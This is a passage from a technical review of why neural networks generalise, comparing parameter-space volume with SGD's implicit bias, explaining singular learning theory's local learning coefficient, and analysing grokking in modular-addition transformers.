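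Here $P(f)$ is the volume of $f$, and $P(S)$ is the total volume of the functions that fit the training data, which is the marginal likelihood. For the neuron with three training examples, "always 0" has a posterior of 12/13. The other probability, $P_{SGD}(f\mid S)$, is the chance that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at $f$. You can estimate it by training the same architecture many times and counting how often each function turns up. Two runs count as the same function if they give the same answers on a set of test inputs.

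Nobody can measure $P_B$ for realistic training sets by drawing random networks, because almost none of them fit the data. Mingard and colleagues instead estimated it with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. As random networks get very wide, the distribution of the functions they compute approaches a Gaussian process. Across a range of architectures and datasets, the two probabilities correlated "remarkably well", and the posterior strongly favoured functions with low error and low complexity. They concluded that the mapping from parameters to functions is the main reason networks generalise and that nothing special about SGD is needed.

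Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Relying on correlation is also a problem, because when probabilities differ by factors of millions, two sets of them can correlate very closely and still differ tenfold on individual functions. If the best functions were ten times as likely under SGD as under the posterior, test accuracy could differ greatly. Mingard and colleagues accept that differences remain and depend on how the optimiser is tuned, but regard them as second-order effects.

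### How gradient descent finds the smallest solution

The rival explanation is the implicit bias of gradient descent, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the path of the optimiser. Two weights are enough to show how it arises. A model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). With the loss $\ell = \tfrac12(w_1+2w_2-5)^2$, the gradient is

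$$\nabla \ell = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient changes size during training but always lies along the direction (1, 2), so weights that start at (0, 0) can only move along the line where $w_2$ is twice $w_1$. With a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining error each time, and converge to (1, 2).

The solution closest to zero is (1, 2). Its squared length is 5, against 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). The loss doesn't reward small weights, so gradient descent reaches this solution only because of its starting point and the direction of its steps. Guess and check doesn't favour small weights if it draws both weights uniformly between −10 and 10, because the settings that very nearly fit have values of $w_1$ spread evenly over that range. For the new input (1, 0), gradient descent predicts 1, while guess and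 check could predict anything from −10 to 10.

The smallest solution can be wrong. If the true weights are (5, 0), the correct output for (1, 0) is 5, and gradient descent's solution gives an output far from that. So implicit bias, like a prior, relies on an assumption about the world.

The result also depends on the starting point. Gradient descent never changes the part of the weights at right angles to (1, 2), so a start at (2, 0) leads to (2.6, 1.2). If you draw the starting weights from a bell curve around zero, the end points scatter around (1, 2) exactly as the posterior does with that bell curve as the prior. This is a simple case of Lyle and colleagues' result for linear models. Gradient descent can therefore sample exactly from the posterior or always reach the same solution, depending on how the starting weights are chosen.

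Researchers have found similar preferences in larger models. Peleg and Hein cite a 2018 result by Soudry and co-workers that, when a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest examples. Madhow and Wang list other work in which gradient methods favour small weights, low-rank matrices, or flat regions of the loss. They also note that networks generalise with many optimisers and loss functions, which makes it doubtful that the special properties of one optimiser fully explain generalisation.

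### Guess and check against SGD

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis by comparing SGD with guess and check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies all the training images correctly. They used LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. The training sets contained between 2 and 32 images. The two methods produced comparable test accuracy. Fitting the training images does not guarantee good test accuracy, since, according to Chiang's slides on the paper, some weight settings classify every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly.

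*Loss Landscapes are all you need* also tests two search methods that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other looks for improvements at random near the best weights found so far. The paper's conference slides compare these methods with SGD on ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training images. Chiang describes the accuracies as similar but says these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods search step by step from a starting point, as gradient descent does, so they may not reach solutions in proportion to the solutions' volume.

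The agreement between guess and check and SGD depended on comparing networks with similar losses. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still have different losses, because the loss also depends on how confident they are. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights to make losses comparable before matching networks on loss. Chiang acknowledges in the slides that SGD would otherwise do much better, because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher losses. This matters because gradient descent works by lowering the loss, so matching networks on loss removes part of the advantage that the experiment was supposed to measure.

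Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison without matching on loss. They made 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. They then switched SGD to Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's random starting weights according to the layer's size. SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess and check stayed about the same.

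The original starting weights were too large for SGD. Large weights make a network very confident, so once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny, and training practically stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images. Guess and check avoids this problem because the size of the weights doesn't affect which class the network predicts. In a ReLU network like LeNet, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs, so the same class still has the larger output. SGD's improvement therefore can't come from a better prior, since shrinking the prior changes which classifiers SGD finds but not the ones that guess and check finds.

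In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, and their average test accuracy was 82.5%. Further training raised it to 95%. SGD had moved away from the typical parameter settings that fit the training data, towards a smaller set that generalises better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD simply finds whichever kind of solution takes up the most parameter space.

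The architecture still accounts for much of the generalisation. Guessing between two digits is right about 50% of the time, so random networks that fit only 16 images beat chance by 33 percentage points, compared with 46 for SGD. On this task, then, the volume of parameter space was enough to produce about 70% of SGD's improvement over chance.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet (from 269 parameters to 43,746 on the MNIST digits), a fully connected network and a small ResNet. SGD's accuracy rose with width on all three. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight rise for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10, and the chance that a random network fits the training images barely changed. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, whereas if the architecture did most of the selecting, changing the width should have affected random and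 trained networks alike.

This contradicted Chiang and colleagues, who had reported that guess and check does better with larger models. Their comparison again matched networks on a rescaled loss, and Peleg and Hein found that the conclusion depends on how the loss is rescaled. When they adjusted for the size of the weights differently, wider networks did worse. The plain average over all networks that fit the data avoids this choice.

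To test depth, Peleg and Hein started with a narrow LeNet of 4,753 parameters and removed layers until 198 parameters were left. Guess and check did consistently worse with more layers, and SGD did worse or stayed level. Random draws were also less likely to fit the training images when the network was deeper. Since both methods responded similarly, they attribute the effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and deep networks do very well with enough data.

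*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studied width and depth mathematically and reached almost the opposite conclusion. It used matrix factorisation, in which the network is a product of weight matrices and has to recover a hidden matrix from partial information. The hidden matrix has low rank, so its rows follow a few common patterns. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is 2, 4 and the second begins with 3, the missing number must be 6.

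Guess and check provably gets worse as the factors get wider. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so with enough width the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the training data then doesn't help, because knowing three entries doesn't help predict the fourth. Gradient descent from small starting weights can still recover the missing entries because it is biased towards low-rank matrices, so the implicit bias is necessary in this case.

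However, guess and check improves with depth. The product of many random matrices tends towards rank one, so random sampling is biased towards rank-one matrices and will usually fill in the missing entries correctly if the hidden matrix also has rank one. Experiments with 5-by-5 matrices agreed with both theorems. But the result for depth depends on the architecture matching the target, and there is no reason to expect the same match for images of digits. The theorem is therefore compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth hurts.

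### More training data

The guess-and-check experiments used very little data because the number of guesses needed grows so quickly. A random labelling of 32 images in two classes is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Networks can do better than random labelling, but the number of guesses still rises steeply with each image, and faster with ten classes.

Pakman and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating how many settings of the weights have each combination of training and test accuracy, without waiting for a random draw to fit. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, takes a random walk through the weights and steers away from combinations it has visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all the combinations equally often shows how common each one is. They used three networks with 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each either −1 or 1, and the longest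 run took 645 hours. They compared the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks with the test accuracy after gradient training. The table below gives the results for the smallest network. Ordinary gradient descent uses all the training images at every step, and SGD uses small batches.

| Dataset and training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
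| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all three networks and both datasets, gradient training led by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images, by 6 to 17 points with 300, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. With more data, the test accuracies of networks that fit the training set clustered more tightly, so SGD had less to gain from finding an unusually good one.

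Pakman and colleagues think this explains a conflict between earlier results. Peleg and Hein used up to 32 images in their main tests and found a clear advantage for SGD. Yang and co-workers (2026) used much larger training sets and a method borrowed from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the typical network with a low training loss generalised about as well as a carefully tuned SGD network, or better, though in one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough. Both findings can be correct if SGD's advantage shrinks with more data.

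The explanation is plausible, but the trend is not clear. The gap grew again between 300 and 600 images in four of the twelve comparisons, and gradient training was still ahead in every one. Some of the narrowing is also to be expected as both methods get closer to 100%. Counting errors instead gives a mixed result. On MNIST, for the network in the table, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. So more data reduced gradient descent's advantage in percentage points, but on MNIST it didn't reduce the relative advantage.

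### How far the tests reach

The studies agree that a random network that fits its training data usually does much better than chance on new images, and that SGD with suitable starting weights does better still, at least when data are scarce. They disagree about how network size affects random sampling.

| Study | Task | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
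| Chiang and colleagues | two classes, 2–32 images | better, at equal loss | — |
| Peleg and Hein | two classes, mostly up to 32 images | little change | worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | recovering a hidden matrix | worse | better |
| Pakman and colleagues | ten classes, 30–600 images | better in five of six cases | better in three of six cases |

Extrapolating from these experiments to much larger networks would be a mistake, given so much disagreement. The image networks had between 198 and about 152,000 parameters and at most a few hundred training images. Even Zhang and colleagues' Inception network from 2016 was more than ten times as large as the largest of them. Pakman and colleagues also point out that their networks differ from ordinary ones because the weights can only be −1 or 1.

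Another approach works on larger networks but addresses a narrower question, which is how much volume surrounds a given trained network. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) recount a 2020 experiment by Huang and co-workers, who trained some networks with extra, wrongly labelled images. These networks reached solutions with much smaller volumes around them than networks trained on the original images alone. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance that a randomly drawn network would behave almost exactly like a given trained one. They have applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters.

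These results fit the volume hypothesis, but they measure one neighbourhood at a time, while random sampling depends on the total volume of good and bad solutions. If each bad solution has a millionth of the volume of a good one but there are a billion times as many bad ones, the bad ones still take up more space in total.

All the image tests also measure accuracy on new draws from the training distribution, and that measure cannot separate Nested from Equal-Count in the bracket task. The random seed can decide which of those two rules a network learns, but you would expect that both from a sampler that chooses by volume and from gradient descent starting at different points. Telling these explanations apart would require estimating the volume of parameter space each rule occupies and checking whether SGD finds the rules in proportion to those volumes.

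## How the preferred solution changes as data accumulates

The volume of parameter space that fits the data shrinks as data accumulate, and it shrinks faster around some solutions than around others. A Bayesian posterior can therefore concentrate around one solution after a thousand examples and around a different one after ten thousand. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory predicts when this change happens.

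### Why counting parameters fails

The classical approximation to the log marginal likelihood is the log likelihood at the best parameter setting minus $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of examples and log the natural logarithm. For Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 photographs, the penalty is about 8.9 million. Predicting every label perfectly raises the log likelihood by only 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000, compared with guessing among the ten classes. By this measure, any network with more than about 21,000 parameters scores worse than guessing on this dataset, even with perfect predictions.

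The formula assumes many more examples than parameters, which is part of the trouble. It also assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the best one. Statisticians call models that meet these last two conditions regular and all others singular, and neural networks are singular. Take a network with two layers of one weight each, which outputs $w_1w_2x$. If the correct output is $x$, every point on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). The data can determine only the product of the two weights, so the penalty should be for one parameter.

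Counting only the directions in which the loss rises would fix this on the curve, but not when the correct output is always 0. The settings with zero loss then form two crossing lines, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$. From the crossing point, the loss stays at zero along each line but rises as the fourth power of distance in every other direction, and no simple count of directions describes that shape.

### The local learning coefficient

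Watanabe's theory measures volume instead. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the settings near a solution $w^*$ whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ gets small,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon})^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues proposed it as a measure of complexity for deep networks. The constant $c$ and the multiplicity $m$, a whole number, matter less.

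With one parameter, the volume is a width. If the loss is $w^2$, the settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4.

| Allowed rise in loss, $\varepsilon$ | Width for $w^2$ | Width for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
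| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance becomes a hundred times stricter, the quadratic minimum gets ten times narrower, but the quartic one gets only about three times narrower. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that its parameters don't need to be specified very precisely.

The LLC differs from the usual measures of flatness, which are based on curvature. The minimum of $100w^2$ is a tenth as wide as that of $w^2$ at every tolerance, but as the tolerance decreases, both widths shrink at the same rate, so the LLC is 1/2 for both. Rescaling the weights can also change curvature-based measures even when the function stays the same. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that such rescaling doesn't change the LLC.

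For a regular model, the LLC is $d/2$, which gives the classical penalty. For a singular model it is smaller, and $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of parameters. The two-weight network has an LLC of 1/2 everywhere on the curve, including where the lines cross, but $m$ is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere. For a Bayesian learner, *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected error on new draws from the training distribution as $\lambda/n$, so solutions with a lower LLC predict better.

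### The free energy formula

Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above a region's minimum contribute little to the region's marginal likelihood, which is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times $V(1/n)$. This volume shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

$$F_n \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda\log n$$

The free energy also includes smaller terms, some of them constants that depend on the prior. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 multiplies the first term, for fit, by ten but the second, for simplicity, by only 4/3, so fit matters increasingly more than simplicity as data accumulates.

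Suppose solution A is simple and solution B is more complex but fits better. The posterior prefers A as long as $nL_A + \lambda_A\log n$ is less than $nL_B + \lambda_B\log n$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}{L_A-L_B}$$

The preferred solution changes when $n/\log n$ equals the gap in complexity divided by the gap in loss. If the gaps are 10 and 0.01, $n/\log n$ has to reach 1,000, which happens at about $n = 9{,}100$. The equation has another root just above $n = 1$, but the formula applies only to large samples.

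The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds favour the simple solution by about 100 to 1 at 8,600 examples, and the complex one by about 74 to 1 at 9,600. If the loss gap were 0.005, the switch would come at about 19,800 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a problem here for AI alignment. The behaviour developers want may be complicated, and a simpler shortcut may fit almost all the training data. Even if the intended behaviour is the unique best fit, the posterior can put more probability on the shortcut until there is enough data.

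More data would eventually solve that problem, but it can't break an exact tie in loss. If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, as Wang and Murfet point out, and the odds in favour of this simpler solution grow as $n$ raised to the power of the difference in LLC. In the bracket task, where Nested and Equal-Count tie, another million strings of the same kind would only shift the posterior further towards whichever rule has the lower LLC.

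### Pentagons and hexagons

The formula holds in the limit of large $n$, so it might fail at any particular sample size. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough for them to derive some of the LLCs exactly. The network is an autoencoder, trained to compress six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each input's two weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane.

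In the solutions that matter most, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon represents all six inputs, while the pentagon represents only five. In the pentagon, the sixth input's arrow and bias can vary without affecting the loss. This leaves three parameters free, so the pentagon's LLC is 3/2 lower than the hexagon's.

| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
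| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The gaps are 1.5 and 0.02055, which would put the switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term for the prior, which favours small weights and so counts against the hexagon's longer arrows. This raised the prediction to 601. In samples they drew using ten datasets at each sample size, the posterior switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

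This is good evidence for the theory of Bayesian learning. Including one of the smaller terms raised the predicted switching point by about a third, which shows how much these terms can matter. Chen and colleagues say that the terms are not well understood in general. They also warn against reading much into the results below 400 examples, where the samples became hard to classify and the formula may not apply.

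### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can derive the LLC of a large trained network, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained weights $w^*$, let the weights wander nearby, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

The average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

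where $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling avoids high losses and $\gamma$ how closely it stays to $w^*$. The one-parameter examples show why this works. If $\gamma$ is zero, the average of $w^2$ is $1/(2n\beta)$ for the quadratic loss, and the average of $w^4$ is $1/(4n\beta)$ for the quartic. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct LLCs.

The usual way to draw the weights is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each step. It needs careful tuning because, according to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the sampling must cover the whole minimum without reaching neighbouring ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* notes that it can also take many passes through the data to settle. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some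 of their polygons, although a true LLC can't be negative. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, compared estimates of the learning coefficient with known values. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a bottleneck of $r$ units, the theoretical value is $100r - 0.5r^2$. The estimates followed $87.3r - 0.43r^2$, a curve of the right shape but about 13% too low. For polynomials, which are regular models, the estimates fell below the expected value of half the degree. He attributes this to the limited range of inputs he used, on which different polynomials can agree.

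That can't be quite right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A likelier reason is that high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are tiny, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss. He also used up to twice as many coefficients as data points, so the data leaves some combinations of coefficients undetermined. Either way, sampling measures how flat the loss is at some finite scale, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

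### Compressing language models

An independent check on the estimates comes from compression. If many nearby settings work almost as well as the trained one, you can round the weights coarsely without doing much harm. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive an approximate number of bits needed per weight to keep the rise in loss below $\varepsilon$:

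$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For a tolerance of 0.001, a regular model needs about five bits per weight, while a model with the same number of weights but a fifth of the LLC needs about one.

They tested the relationship on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimated LLCs tolerated less rounding. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training ($R^2$ = 0.98).

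This result is encouraging because nobody knows the true LLCs of models this large. But the $R^2$ excludes the checkpoints that did not lie on the straight part. Both quantities also rise steadily during training, so they would correlate to some extent even if they were unrelated. The derivation assumes a small tolerance, and 0.5 is not small, although Urdshals and colleagues report similar results for other tolerances. They say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values.

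### From posteriors to training runs

This theory describes how a posterior changes as examples are added, whereas the autoencoder experiments trained a single network on a fixed set of examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions SGD favours at step $t$ resemble those the posterior favours at some sample size that grows with $t$. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD training.

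There are theoretical reasons to expect a connection between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. *Math for AI safety* cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a network that already fits the data perfectly and keeps moving under gradient steps with added noise. The noise pulls the network towards more singular solutions, where the posterior also concentrates, and the pull becomes extremely strong near them. But the only noise in ordinary SGD comes from its random batches, so this result may not apply to it.

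Chen and colleagues also trained their autoencoder with SGD, on 1,000 examples. The loss had long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the plateaus matched known solutions from the same family of polygons. At each drop in loss, the estimated LLC jumped. Training thus moved from simple solutions that fit badly to complex ones that fit better, in the same direction as the posterior moves when data are added. Elliott and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small reinforcement-learning task, and *From Global to Local* (2025) cites several studies in which changes in the LLC during training coincided with changes in the network's behaviour.

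From these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. The free energy formula predicted a counterpart for most of the transitions they saw. It was inconclusive for two, because the predicted switch came at such small sample sizes that minor errors in the LLC could remove it.

A switch in the posterior need not occur in training. Chen and colleagues confirmed one such switch, from the pentagon to the hexagon, but no training run made it, even though the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon with 1,000 examples. They suggest that a region of high loss may separate the two, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at any given step. They state that there is no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions in training.

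Grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later, is a harder case for the idea that training steps act like additional examples. Cullen and colleagues treat it as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC, when both have almost no training loss. The autoencoder moved the other way, from low LLC to high. If the losses are practically equal, the formula gives the simpler solution more posterior weight at every large sample size, so adding examples would not move the posterior from the memorising solution to the generalising one. Cullen and colleagues therefore don't equate sample size with training time. They use the LLC to identify the preferred solution, and treat when, or whether, the network reaches it as a matter of SGD dynamics.

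Lakkapragada also tried to predict the timing from free energy, using a law from chemistry that relates the speed of a reaction to energy. He trained 500 networks on modular addition, and in the 168 that grokked, the change in free energy was only weakly related to how long the transition took. On the toy autoencoder, even the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected transitions. The test isn't decisive because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the energy barrier between the starting and final states, and he measured only the difference in free energy between them. He lists a way to estimate the barriers as future work.

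The posterior can still be useful even if training steps don't correspond to numbers of examples. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, treat the neighbourhood of a half-trained network as a small Bayesian model. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate grids in which the filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Sampling around the network's weights at different points in training suggested that it would learn about these paths more easily from sparsely filled grids. When they retrained it, it learned to produce the paths faster on data weighted towards sparse grids than on data weighted towards dense ones.

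## How a generalising algorithm replaces a memorising one in grokking

In grokking, a network first gets every training example right while failing on new ones, and only much later learns to get the new ones right too. A single training run therefore produces a memorising solution followed by a generalising one. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers trained to fill in the blanks of a table.

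The table might give $a+b$ or $a/b$ modulo 97 for every pair of numbers. The network trained on some of the entries and was tested on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, on division with half the table used for training, the network reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly moved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The test entries were a random share of the same table, so this is generalisation to new draws from the training distribution.

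The delay between memorising and generalising depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data there was little delay. On one operation, $x^3+xy^2+y$, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay helped most of the changes to the training method that were tested, requiring less than half as much data as most of the others.

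### The algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network computes after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

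The trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Counting up to 113 then makes exactly $k$ full turns, so the angles wrap round just as the numbers do. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding, which is the network's first layer, converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles.
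2. The middle layers multiply these to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two angles.
3. The output layers compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for each possible answer $c$. This equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer and is smaller otherwise.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

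The generalising algorithm needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

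There is strong evidence that the network was using this algorithm. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%, so what remained of the network's other computations was evidently slightly harmful.

Nanda and colleagues then measured two losses at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

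| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The general algorithm was therefore forming for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. Test accuracy stayed low because the memorising part of the network was still producing wrong answers on the test pairs. Once weight decay had removed enough of that part, the general algorithm determined the network's answers.

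These measures cannot give advance warning, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying network internals, reports that researchers still typically apply such measures after the fact.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Why should a network that already gets every training example right replace its algorithm? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general algorithm achieves the same training performance with smaller weights. They call a mechanism inside the network that maps inputs to outputs a circuit. The outputs are logits, which are scores for each possible answer. Training minimises

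$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ the strength of weight decay. The first term keeps falling as the correct answer's logit pulls further ahead of the others, even after every answer is right. That usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

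This explains the switch, but the delay requires the general circuit to be slower to learn than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. The simulation showed grokking when the generally correct table was more efficient but slower to learn. When that table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

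Memorising should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because each extra example has to be stored, whereas a general rule already covers it. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored example adds 1 to the weight penalty and the rule adds 500 however many examples there are. The two penalties are then equal at 500 examples, and the rule's is smaller above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

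In the autoencoder example of pentagons and hexagons, more data shifted the posterior towards the more complex solution because it fitted better. In grokking, both solutions fit perfectly, and more data favours the general rule because the memorising solution must become more complex to fit the extra examples. This argument wouldn't help to choose between Nested and Equal-Count in the bracket task. Both rules already cover every new string of the kind used in training, so neither has to become more complex when such strings are added.

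To test the theory, Varma and colleagues first trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. With more data, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while networks that used the trigonometric algorithm needed weights of the same size whatever the dataset size. But efficiency varied a lot with the random seed, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some of the generalising ones.

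Varma and colleagues also made a more surprising prediction, that generalisation should be reversible. They took networks that had learned modular addition from the full table and kept training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the networks had seen nothing that contradicted the rule. The paper calls this ungrokking. The theory also predicts that this size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which scales the penalty on both circuits equally. The test accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided, and the same was true of most of the other tasks they tried.

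They expected that some networks near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. They trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with middling test accuracy after a delay. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed for such mixtures but didn't require them.

The critical size depends on the weights from which training starts. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. They also found that, on small datasets, networks starting from the general solution ended with a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights. So the more efficient solution is better by the training objective, but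 gradient descent may still fail to reach it.

### Which solution is preferred and when training reaches it

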